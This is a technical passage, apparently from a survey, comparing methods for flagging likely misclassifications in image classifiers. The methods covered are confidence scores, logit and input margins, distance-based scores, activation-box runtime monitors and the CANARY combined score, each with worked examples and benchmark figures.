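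How often confident errors occur depends on the network and on what counts as confident. For the four networks with standard training that Dadalto and colleagues tested, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted between 26% and 45% of the errors. These accepted errors made up about 1.2% of all inputs for the best network, which was right 95.4% of the time, and nearly 12% for the weakest, which was right 73.8% of the time. "Confident" here means scoring above the lowest 5% of correct predictions, which is a looser standard than a fixed probability such as 0.98.

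The factory inspection described earlier uses a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.95. The classifier passed 891 parts with at least that much confidence, and 17 of them were defective. Those 17 were nearly all of the defects it missed, but they were only 1.9% of the 891 parts, and a calibrated score of 0.95 would allow up to 5%. So a confidence cut-off can miss nearly all the errors that matter even when the classifier is not overconfident on average.

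A different formula for computing confidence from the logits is unlikely to solve this, because a correct prediction and an error with the same logits would still get the same score. Shin and Kim point out that MSP also discards most of what the network has computed. In one of their networks the feature vector has 768 dimensions, and at any given input a small change in 767 of them barely affects the MSP. They therefore combine MSP with a distance-based measure of how typical the feature vector is of the predicted class. On the harder photographs, this raised the average AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network with the poorest MSP, and from 0.854 to 0.855 for the one with the best. The combined score still misses errors whose feature vectors look typical of the wrong class.

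## Closeness to the decision boundary as the criterion

A second family of rules flags inputs that lie close to the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the input would overturn the label even if the network is confident in it. The logit margin measures closeness in the network's output, as the gap between the two highest logits. The input margin measures it in the input space, as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label. Inputs with smaller margins are more suspicious, so the score s(x) is the negative of the margin.

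### The logit margin

In the previous section, the logit margin ranked input A, with logits of (4.0, 3.5, 0), as more suspicious than input B, with (2.0, 0.9, 0.9), while MSP ranked them the other way round. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, write MSP in a form that explains the reversal:

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp(−gapₖ))

The sum runs over every class except the predicted one, and gapₖ is the predicted class's logit minus the logit of class k. A's gaps of 0.5 and 4.0 contribute 0.607 and 0.018, which add up to 0.625. B's two gaps of 1.1 contribute 0.333 each, for a total of 0.666. B's two rival classes together have more probability than A's single close rival, but the logit margin depends only on the closest rival.

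Like entropy and DOCTOR, the logit margin can improve on MSP only when the softmax probabilities are wrong. Its advantage is that multiplying all the logits by a constant never changes how it ranks inputs, so nobody has to choose a temperature.

The choice between the logit margin and MSP hardly matters on ordinary test images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared the two scores on 16 combinations of a convolutional network and an image collection. The average AUROC was 0.874 for the logit margin and 0.876 for MSP. On vision transformers, a newer type of network, it was 0.895 for the logit margin and 0.891 for MSP. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, the logit margin still had an AUROC of 0.773, so it retains some information about confident errors. This figure is rough because each run had only about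 15 such errors.

The difference between the logit margin and MSP can be much larger when some inputs belong to none of the classifier's classes. Liang and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with pictures of things outside its 1,000 classes, for which any label is wrong. With the logit margin, flagging more inputs lowered the error rate among the rest, as it should. With MSP, the error rate rose again as the share of inputs left unflagged approached zero, almost returning to its level with no flagging. Many of the predictions with the highest MSP were evidently for pictures of things outside the network's classes.

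*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that rank possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. One of them, Exomiser, scores genes by how well they fit the patient's findings. On the rarest diseases, its first choice was right in 13.3% of cases. Among the 10% of cases with the widest margin between the top two scores, it was right in 29.0%. The top score alone gave no reliable rule for choosing which cases to accept. Some patients' scores may run high or low across all candidates, and the margin removes that shared level. The margin may work less well for other classifiers, because the shared level it discards could help predict errors.

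The level that the scores share can also be evidence that any candidate fits at all, and the gap discards it. In a document-search test, Jiang and colleagues removed the relevant documents for some queries, and the gap was then the worst of three signals for telling whether the collection still held a right answer. MSP also depends only on gaps, so it gives logits of (12.0, 10.5) and (2.0, 0.5) the same score, even if only the first pair comes from an input that resembles a known class. Jiang and colleagues also prove that unlabelled scores alone cannot show whether switching from the top score to the gap will help, so a team has to test the switch on labelled cases.

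### The input margin of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the input margin has an exact formula. Suppose a classifier labels a point x by the sign of the score w·x + b, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero, and at x = (3, 1) the score is 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8. The input margin is the distance from x to that line, which depends on how we measure the size of a change to x.

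In Euclidean distance, the shortest route runs straight along w, and the score falls by ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5 for each unit travelled:

input margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ = 8 / 5 = 1.6

The route ends at (2.04, −0.28), where the score is exactly zero.

The other common measure is the largest change to any single coordinate. Lowering both coordinates by t reduces the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, and no other change of that size reduces it more. The input margin is therefore 8/7, or about 1.14. Research on images mostly uses this measure, because a bound on it limits how much any one pixel can change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 8/255 means no pixel changes by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

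The example also shows why a score is not a distance. If we multiply w and b by 10, the score at x rises to 80, but the boundary does not move and the input margin is still 1.6. To convert a gap between scores into a distance, we must divide it by the rate at which the gap shrinks along the way to the boundary. That rate is the same everywhere in a linear classifier but varies from input to input in a deep network, so two scans with the same logit margin can have very different input margins.

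### Why deep networks need estimates

Many deep networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network behaves like a linear classifier and the formula above applies. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, each with its own linear formula, and the nearest boundary point may occur under any of them.

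*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that finding the exact input margin of such a network is an NP-complete problem, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. The paper also proves that, for one way of measuring distance, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer even within a factor of roughly ln n, unless all NP-complete problems have efficient solutions. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports exact margins, but for a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. Exact methods have since improved, and *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) puts their practical limit at about 100,000 units.

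A system in use therefore has to estimate the input margin, usually by attacking its own input. If it finds a change of size r that flips the label, the margin is at most r. If it finds none, the margin may still be smaller than r, because the search may have missed a direction that flips the label. These estimates tend to be too high, so an input can look safer than it is.

### RR-BS and RR-Fast

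Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, use the input margin, which they call the robust radius, to detect misclassified images. They argue that this task needs a quick estimate more than an exact one, and propose two estimators.

RR-BS searches along a single direction. It first computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would weaken the predicted label. It then moves every pixel by the same amount r in the direction that weakens the label and checks whether the label has flipped. If not, it doubles r and tries again. Once the label flips, it repeatedly halves the interval between the largest r that left the label unchanged and the smallest r that flipped it.

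In the linear example, both coordinates decrease and the score at distance r is 8 − 7r. The search starts at r = 0.5. The label does not flip at 0.5 or 1, but it does at 2. It also flips at 1.5 and 1.25 but not at 1.125, so the search converges on 8/7. For an image, RR-BS takes one gradient computation and 25 runs of the network.

RR-Fast replaces the search with a straight-line forecast. It uses the same direction and takes one small step of 0.01 to measure the slope z′ₖ of each logit, meaning how fast it rises or falls per unit of distance. If c is the predicted class and i a rival, their logits at distance t are roughly z_c + t·z′_c and zᵢ + t·z′ᵢ. The rival catches up where the two are equal:

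t = (z_c − zᵢ) / (z′ᵢ − z′_c)

The numerator is never negative, because c has the highest logit. If the rival's slope is greater than c's, t is the distance at which their lines cross. If it is smaller, the gap between them only widens, so RR-Fast sets t to infinity. The estimated margin is the smallest t among the rivals. If we write the linear example as two logits, 8 and 0, with slopes of −7 and 0, the formula again gives 8 / (0 + 7) = 8/7.

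The formula printed in Yan and Weng's paper has the two slopes in the opposite order. In the example it gives −8/7, and their rule for negative values would treat the rival as never catching up. RR-Fast performs almost as well as RR-BS in their tests, so this is probably a misprint that didn't affect their program. An implementation based on the printed formula needs the sign reversed.

### Radius-aware training

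Yan and Weng also change how the network learns, so that its errors end up closer to the boundary than its correct predictions. They start from adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered, within a size limit, to raise the loss (a measure of the network's error on an example) as much as possible. This pushes the boundary away from the training examples, whether the network classifies them correctly or not. Multiplying every example's distance to the boundary by the same factor would not change how the examples rank.

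Radius-aware training therefore treats the two groups differently:

- if the network labels a training image correctly, it trains on the nearby version with the highest loss
- if the network gets the image wrong, it trains on the nearby version with the lowest loss

"Nearby" means that no pixel value changes by more than 0.001. The first rule pushes correctly classified examples away from the boundary. The second penalizes a misclassified example less if a small change would correct it, so training pushes the boundary past it less strongly. Yan and Weng add this loss to the ordinary loss.

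Their results are mixed on whether correct predictions and errors need to be treated separately. On a ResNet18, ordinary adversarial training raised the median radius from 0.00089 to 0.0033 for correct predictions and from 0.00017 to 0.00049 for errors, but the AUROC fell from 0.8293 to 0.8249. They give this as the reason for the separate treatment. On a WideResNet, ordinary adversarial training accounted for most of the benefit, raising the AUROC of the robust radius from 0.9261 to 0.9548. Radius-aware training raised it to 0.9585, but this further gain of 0.0037 is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

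### How well the input margin finds errors

The table gives the AUROC of both scores on networks with radius-aware training. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Images and network | Robust radius (RR-BS) | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.9585 | 0.9373 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.9480 | 0.9412 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.8928 | 0.8935 |
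| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 0.8635 | 0.8693 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.8465 | 0.8679 |

The radius is ahead with 10 classes, level or slightly behind with 100, and clearly behind with 1,000. It also cut the FPR95 from 33.8% to 13.7% on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, but raised it from 47.4% to 53.1% on ImageNet. Even MSP on an ImageNet network with standard training (0.8644) did better than the radius on the specially trained one. Yan and Weng write that their method beats all other confidence scores on every dataset and network, but for ImageNet this is true only if "their method" means the new training combined with MSP.

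They don't explain the reversal. One possible reason is that the radius, like the logit margin, depends on only one competing class, while a photograph with 1,000 possible labels may have many plausible ones. One gradient step may also be worse at finding the nearest boundary when there are so many boundaries. The ImageNet network is also less accurate than the CIFAR-10 ones, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

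A rough estimate of the radius is enough, at least on CIFAR-10. Yan and Weng ran several estimators, including FAB and DeepFool, on the specially trained WideResNet. FAB and DeepFool are older attacks that look for the nearest boundary point in many small steps.

| Score | AUROC | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.937 | 952 |
| RR-Fast | 0.957 | 825 |
| RR-BS | 0.959 | 60 |
| FAB | 0.963 | 18 |
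| DeepFool | 0.958 | 6 |

RR-Fast keeps about three-quarters of FAB's advantage over MSP and runs nearly as fast as MSP, so for a classifier with few classes the input margin is practical to compute and may be worth using. It may also help find errors that confidence scores miss. When Yan and Weng kept only predictions above a probability cut-off and raised that cut-off, every score became worse at finding errors, but the radius worsened less than the others.

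### When the logit margin can replace the input margin

The logit margin requires no extra computation, so it would be a convenient substitute for the input margin if both ranked inputs in the same order. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the two margins agree on the order of every pair of inputs. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for any chosen distance, some cut-off on the logit margin picks out exactly the inputs within that distance of the boundary.

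An example with two images shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose the first has an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 1.4, and the second has an input margin of 0.05 and a logit margin of 0.9. Only the first lies within 0.03 of the boundary, but any logit-margin cut-off high enough to flag it also flags the second.

Real networks meet the condition only approximately. To measure how closely, Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all trained to resist attacks. They used FAB to estimate the input margins of 10,000 test images, then compared the rankings by input margin and by logit margin using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the margins agreed on 84% to 93% of pairs. On these networks, the logit margin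 was very good at finding images whose label could flip within 8/255, with AUROCs from 0.93 to 0.98.

The other two networks had a τ of 0.28 and 0.43. A cut-off that caught 95% of the fragile images would also have flagged more than 80% of the robust ones. One of the two was among the most attack-resistant networks tested, so general robustness did not predict this failure. Ngnawé and colleagues partly fixed the problem in both by training a small network to predict the input margin from the feature vector, using 5,000 images whose margins they had already estimated. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62.

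They suggest that consistency arises when the layers that produce the feature vector roughly preserve distances near the boundary. The last layer is linear, so distance to the boundary in feature space has a formula much like the one for the linear example. For the predicted class c and a rival i with weight vectors w_c and wᵢ, it is

(z_c − zᵢ) / ‖w_c − wᵢ‖

If the weight vectors are all equally far apart, the distance in feature space to the nearest rival's boundary is the logit margin divided by a constant. If distances in feature space are also proportional to distances between images, the logit margin ranks images in the same order as the input margin. Ordinary training does not ensure this second condition. A team using the logit margin to measure distance should check τ on its own network. It should check again if the inputs change, because these tests used images like the ones in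 training.

### Fragility and error

A small input margin means that a small change to the input can flip the predicted label. The margin alone doesn't show whether that label is wrong, because its definition doesn't involve the true label. Ngnawé and colleagues say that a fragility score cannot determine whether a prediction is incorrect, since a fragile input may lie on either side of the boundary.

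Suppose inputs lie on a line, where the true class changes at 0 but the classifier's label changes at 0.3. Inputs at 0.2 and 0.4 are both 0.1 from the classifier's boundary, but only the first is misclassified. All the errors lie between 0 and 0.3, so a rule that flags inputs within 0.3 of the boundary catches every error, along with the correct predictions between 0.3 and 0.6. If the classifier's label changed at 3 instead, the same rule would miss an error at 0.1, which is 2.9 from the boundary.

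Closeness to the boundary is therefore a good sign of error only where the learned boundary runs near the true one. The AUROCs above suggest that this is often the case for accurate classifiers on familiar images. Closeness can be a good sign of error even when tiny perturbations can flip nearly every prediction. Yan and Weng measured a median radius of only 0.00089 for correct predictions, and about a fifth of that for errors. Ranking inputs by margin can still help to find errors on networks where an attacker can flip every label. Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that input margins mean much on such networks, which is reasonable if the aim is to single out the fragile inputs.

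Closeness to the boundary predicts errors less well where classes overlap heavily. Liang and colleagues simulated four clusters of points with a linear classifier, then scattered the points at random. When the scatter was small, most errors still lay near the boundaries and the margin remained the best score. When the scatter was large, many errors lay deep inside the wrong region, and the margin was no longer the best score if the rule flagged only a few points. An attacker can create such errors by pushing an input far past the boundary, as the section on adversarial tests describes.

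Bad training data can remove the warning that closeness to the boundary gives. A classifier that called every scan "benign" would have no boundary, so every input margin would be infinite, yet it would miss every cancer. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (Karr and Ruane, 2026) describes a case close to this extreme, using classifiers that assign short stretches of DNA to one of three viruses. Karr and Ruane counted a stretch as on the boundary if changing one of its 101 letters could change its label. When they added DNA from unrelated organisms, mostly a bacterium, to the training data, the boundary almost vanished. The neural network stopped predicting two of the three viruses, so it could be right on at most a third of the test set, yet changing one letter could change almost none of its labels. Karr and Ruane warn of a "false sense of security" for anyone who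 takes stability as a sign of confidence.

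## Distance from known examples as the criterion

Distance scores measure whether an input resembles anything in the training data, whereas confidence and margin scores depend on the classifier's outputs and how easily they change. A distance score compares the input's feature vector h(x) with the stored feature vectors of labelled examples, called the reference set. An input far from all of them is suspicious. Comparing pixels instead would work badly, because shifting a scan slightly to one side changes nearly every pixel but not the diagnosis.

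### Four ways to measure the distance

The simplest method averages the feature vectors of each class c into a centroid μ꜀ and measures the distance to the nearest one:

centroid score = min꜀ ‖h(x) − μ꜀‖

This treats every direction alike. But the examples of a class may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, so the same distance can be ordinary in one and extreme in the other. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the training examples spread around their own centroids, pooled over all classes. With the sign arranged so that higher means more suspicious, their score is

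Mahalanobis score = min꜀ (h(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ꜀)

If each class has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with this shared spread, a sample's score is higher exactly when its density under the nearest class is lower. Lee and colleagues support the assumption by noting that such a model gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax layer. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because features with other distributions can lead to the same form.

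Nearest-neighbour scores need no assumption about shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales every feature vector to length one, z = h/‖h‖, and takes the distance to the k-th closest stored vector:

nearest-neighbour score = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to get a threshold from the reference set. The method computes the same distance score for each of the n reference examples, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and uses the score at position n(1 − α) as the threshold. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance. The choice of α sets how many reference examples the rule would flag, but not how many errors it will catch.

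None of these three scores uses the label that the classifier gave. The Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) propose in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, does:

Trust Score = (distance to the nearest example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest example of the predicted class)

A Trust Score below 1 means that the input lies closer to another class than to the predicted one. A high score suggests that the prediction is right, so s(x) is the negative of the Trust Score. Before measuring distances, Jiang and colleagues remove a chosen fraction of each class, taking the examples in its sparsest regions, because one stray example could make a wrong label look well supported. The software company Seldon documents an implementation that also offers the option of removing examples whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours. Seldon warns that nearest-neighbour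 methods may be unsuitable when features have very different scales.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network describes each scan with only two numbers, and the reference set holds eight scans:

- benign: (−4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)
- malignant: (−4, 6), (4, 6), (0, 7), (0, 5)

The centroids are (0, 0) and (0, 6). Around them, the scans have a variance of 8 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The classifier labels three new scans, P, Q and R, as benign. The table gives their scores, computed with k = 1 and without rescaling to length one.

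| | P = (3, 0) | Q = (0, 2) | R = (0, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid score | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mahalanobis score | 1.1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trust Score (lower is more suspicious) | 5.8 | 3 | 0.14 |

The centroid score ranks P as more suspicious than Q because P is farther from the benign centroid. The Mahalanobis score ranks Q as more suspicious because benign scans often lie 3 units to the side, as P does, but never 2 units up, as Q does.

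R is the most familiar of the three by the centroid and nearest-neighbour scores because it lies beside a known scan. But that scan is malignant, and the classifier called R benign. Only the Trust Score ranks R most suspicious. A score that measures familiarity alone would miss this kind of error, even though the reference set contains the evidence for it.

### Finding unfamiliar inputs and finding errors

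Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on unfamiliar images. They took a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and mixed in pictures of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, MSP rejected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score 55%. The figure rose to 96% with two refinements, which were to nudge each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it and to combine scores from several layers. (The next section covers Mahalanobis scores on attacked images.)

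That test measured only how well the scores detect unfamiliar images. Shin and Kim tested how well the same kinds of score detect errors. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling wrong labels from right ones, averaged over 77 sets of altered or unusual images in ImageNet classes.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
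| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

MSP beats every distance score on all three networks. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score is worse than guessing, tending to rank correct predictions as more suspicious than errors. It did better on the same network with ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs, where it reached 0.800, compared with 0.822 for MSP. A team can't assume that a distance score that detects unfamiliar images well will also find errors, and the score may behave quite differently when the data changes.

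As the example suggests, the Trust Score does best of the three, because it compares the input's neighbours with the predicted label. Jiang and colleagues found it better than the classifier's own confidence on five small benchmark datasets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Its lead narrowed as they trained a network to higher accuracy. It brought little or no improvement on images, and they call their CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

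When the classes are well separated in a certain sense and there are enough examples, a high enough Trust Score provably means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low enough one means that it disagrees. This isn't a guarantee about errors, because even the best possible classifier gets some ambiguous scans wrong.

### Activation patterns and boxes

Some distance rules give only a yes or no answer. A monitor that uses such a rule stores a region of feature space for each class, covering that class's training examples, and flags an input that falls outside the region for its predicted class. The size of the region serves as a threshold.

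In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record only whether each unit in a layer is on (above zero) or off, so each input produces a string of ones and zeros. For each class, they store the strings of all correctly classified training images, plus every string that differs from one of these in at most γ places. If a correctly classified training image produces 001 and γ is 1, then 101, 011 and 000 also count as known.

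The monitor was tested on handwritten digits, using a network that misclassified 1.19% of them. The first two columns of results come from the paper, and the last is calculated from those columns and the error rate.

| γ | Digits flagged | Flagged digits that were misclassified | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

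Cheng and colleagues highlight γ = 2, where the monitor flags only 0.6% of inputs and almost a third of those are misclassified. But that setting misses 84% of the errors, so γ = 0 might well be better for a safety-critical system. They also monitored a stop sign classifier, using a quarter of the 84 units in one layer. At γ = 3, the monitor flagged 4.58% of the images, and 54.5% of those were misclassified. These percentages match 11 flagged images out of 240, with 6 of the 11 misclassified, so they may be based on only a handful of errors.

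Such monitors offer a guarantee that statistical scores do not. If a monitor reports an unseen pattern, no correctly classified training image of that class produced it. Cheng and colleagues argue that this would make a monitor easier to certify. However, the guarantee is only that the pattern is new, and the classifier had correctly labelled about two-thirds of the digits flagged at γ = 2.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep more detail by recording each unit's lowest and highest values over the correctly classified training examples of a class. These ranges define a box. In the two-dimensional example, the benign box runs from −4 to 4 horizontally and from −1 to 1 vertically, so the monitor accepts P and flags Q and R. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) generalizes both approaches by recording which of several intervals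 each unit's value falls into.

Storing a box takes only two numbers per unit, but the box can enclose a lot of empty space, so an input inside it may be far from any real example. Henzinger and colleagues therefore split each class into clusters and draw a separate box around each cluster.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, add boxes for past mistakes. Each class has one set of boxes around the training examples that the classifier correctly assigned to it and another around those that it wrongly assigned to it. The monitor then gives one of three verdicts:

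- accept, if the input falls in a box of correct examples and in no box of wrong ones
- uncertain, if it falls in both kinds of box
- reject, in every other case

In their worked example, the correctly classified examples of one class form two clusters. The first cluster's box covers 0.078 to 0.222 on the first unit and 0.062 to 0.162 on the second, and the other's covers 0.69 to 0.79 and 0.61 to 0.71. Two misclassified examples lie between these boxes, in a third box covering 0.289 to 0.389 and 0.281 to 0.381. The monitor accepts an input at (0.14, 0.13), which is in the first box, and rejects one at (0.58, 0.56), which is in no box.

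Without clustering, a single box would cover all the correct examples and everything between them. It would contain the whole box of wrong examples, so an input that repeated a known mistake would get "uncertain" instead of "reject". The monitor would also accept the input at (0.58, 0.56).

Many "uncertain" verdicts can therefore mean that the boxes are too large or that the network fails to separate right from wrong predictions in that layer. Shrinking the clusters fixes only the first problem, and shrinking them too far reduces each box to a single training example, so the monitor no longer generalizes.

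Wu and colleagues tested their monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many abnormal inputs until the boxes were made smaller. The network misclassified only about 76 of the digits, so the test measures almost entirely how well the monitors detect clothing.

### Choosing the layer, the classes and the reference examples

Most of these methods use a layer near the output, where examples of the same class tend to lie close together, but that isn't always the best choice. For Wu and colleagues, the output layer worked best on the digits network, but the fourth layer from the end was better in most cases on a network that classifies clothing. They say no general law predicts which layer will be best. Lee and colleagues often detected unfamiliar images better with earlier layers, and their combined score gives each layer a weight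 learned from validation examples. Jiang and colleagues saw little difference between the layers they tried on images. A team therefore has to compare layers on its own labelled errors.

Scores from different layers have different scales, so adding them directly could let one layer dominate. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) converts each score to a p-value, roughly the share of normal inputs that would score at least as high, and then combines the p-values.

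An input can look more or less suspicious depending on which classes it is compared with. In the two-dimensional example, R has the lowest centroid score when it is compared with both classes. When it is compared with only the predicted class, benign, its score rises from 1.5 to 4.5 and it becomes the most suspicious of the three. Lee and colleagues use the nearest class, which suits finding inputs unlike any known class. Henzinger and colleagues use only the predicted class, which can also catch an input that resembles known examples but has been given the wrong label. Raghuram and colleagues compare the input with the predicted class and with every class it might really belong to, because an attacked image still comes from one of the known classes.

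Training examples that the classifier got wrong can cause the monitor to miss similar errors. If the classifier called a malignant training scan benign and the reference set stores that scan under its predicted label, the benign region grows to include it, and the monitor will accept the same mistake on new scans. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by storing only correctly classified examples. Henzinger and colleagues do the same, and report that leaving out the misclassified examples reduced the share of abnormal inputs that their monitor missed.

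Storing the scan under its true label has the opposite effect on the Trust Score. A similar scan that the classifier also labels benign would get a low score because it lies close to a malignant example. Wu and colleagues' separate boxes also use misclassified examples, but accurate networks make few mistakes. Their digits network classified 99.76% of 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 mistakes, or about 14 per class. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such monitors, notes that the methods it presents are generic and don't specify which layer to monitor or how to treat misclassified inputs.

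### CANARY: what distance adds to confidence

MSP usually finds errors better than distance does, but distance may still add something to it. Shin and Kim designed their method, CANARY, to test whether it does. They begin with the blind spot mentioned earlier, that at any given input, small steps in all but one direction of feature space barely change the MSP. This argument holds only for small steps, and it shows where extra information could lie but not whether any of it helps to predict errors.

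To find out, Shin and Kim ran a factorial experiment, which varies several design choices in combination. They removed the main directions of variation from each feature vector and measured how unusual the remainder, called the residual, was. The experiment varied three choices:

- the basis, meaning the method for finding the main directions
- the distance, such as nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis
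- the conditioning, meaning whether to compare the input with all training examples or only with those of its predicted class

When the residual score was used alone on ViT-B/16, conditioning mattered most, changing AUROC by 5.6 points (0.056), compared with 2.1 for the basis and 1.5 for the distance. But when Shin and Kim combined the score with MSP, the advantage of comparing with the predicted class shrank to about 0.2 points on every network. They attribute this to the last layer already computing its confidence largely from closeness to the predicted class. A distance score's own AUROC is therefore a poor guide to its value alongside MSP, so a team should test the combination.

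They kept the comparison with the predicted class anyway, because it worked better on photographs that networks often misclassify. On ImageNet-A, a collection of such photographs, it improved on MSP for every network, whereas a comparison with all classes helped less and did worse than MSP for ViT-B/16. They used nearest neighbours to estimate distance. Among the estimators they compared on six networks, this one was the best on four and within 0.006 AUROC of the best on the other two.

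CANARY needs no retraining and works in four steps:

1. Take the feature vectors of the correctly classified training images. Find their mean μ and, by principal component analysis (PCA), the K = 512 directions V in which they vary most. The residual of an input is r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(h(x) − μ).
2. Measure the distance d(x) from r(x) to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the stored residuals of the predicted class.
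3. Convert both signals to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images. Let sᵣ be the share of them with a distance greater than d(x), and sₘ the share with an MSP no higher than that of x.
4. Combine them as S(x) = w ln sₘ + (1 − w) ln sᵣ. A lower S is more suspicious.

The weight w is the only quantity tuned for each network, and tuning it takes only ordinary validation images with known labels.

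Suppose one image has a high MSP but an unusual residual, with sₘ = 0.6 and sᵣ = 0.02. Another has a lower MSP and an ordinary residual, with sₘ = 0.3 and sᵣ = 0.5. At w = 0.8, their scores are −1.19 and −1.10, so the first is more suspicious despite its higher MSP. At w = 0.95, the scores are −0.68 and −1.18, so the second is more suspicious. If d(x) exceeds every validation distance, sᵣ is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so an implementation needs to set a small minimum value for sᵣ.

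The PCA step seems to matter less than Shin and Kim argue. They write that a score is redundant unless it removes the main directions. Yet when they varied K from zero, which removes nothing, to 90% of the dimensions, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. Their explanation is that MSP already supplies the information in those directions, so leaving them in does no harm. The main benefit of PCA may then be practical, since the residuals take less space to store and search.

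Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks with 77 image sets each, or 385 settings. It matched or improved on the AUROC of MSP in 379 of them, and the largest loss in the other six was 0.0002. The count makes the test sound more varied than it was, because 375 of the settings use artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, applied to the same photographs. The average gains are small:

| Network | MSP | CANARY | Gain | Weight w |
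|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 | 0.70 |

A gain of 0.0008 means that CANARY correctly orders about eight more of every 10,000 pairs of an error and a correct prediction. On EfficientNet-B4, it correctly orders 88 more. The gains tend to be larger where MSP ranks ordinary validation images less well. To check whether model design alone explained this, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed in their final training. The one with the weaker MSP gained 0.0042 and the other 0.0008. A team can therefore use its validation data to estimate whether CANARY is worth adding. CANARY needs little storage or computing time, with about 0.6 GB of stored residuals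 for ViT-B/16 and 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

CANARY's largest reported gain on any image set was on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. It raised the AUROC of EfficientNet-B4 from 0.813 to 0.841. But fDBD, a score based on distance to the decision boundary in feature space, reached 0.851, and it beat CANARY on ImageNet-R for all five networks. Over all 385 settings, fDBD matched or beat MSP in only 40, and it fell short of MSP by as much as 0.066. CANARY is the safer addition for a system that can't predict how its inputs will change, but a team that expects a particular kind of change may find a better score by testing several on labelled examples of it.

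## Instability under small changes as the criterion

Another way to check a label is to alter the input slightly, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. If a scan's label changes from "malignant" to "benign" after a two-degree rotation that a radiologist would hardly notice, the first label is suspect. The input margin also measures how much an input can change before its label does, but it is based on the worst possible change, which a program has to search for. This method instead uses a few ordinary changes that the designer chooses in advance, such as rotation, blur or compression. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when the internal layers are inaccessible.

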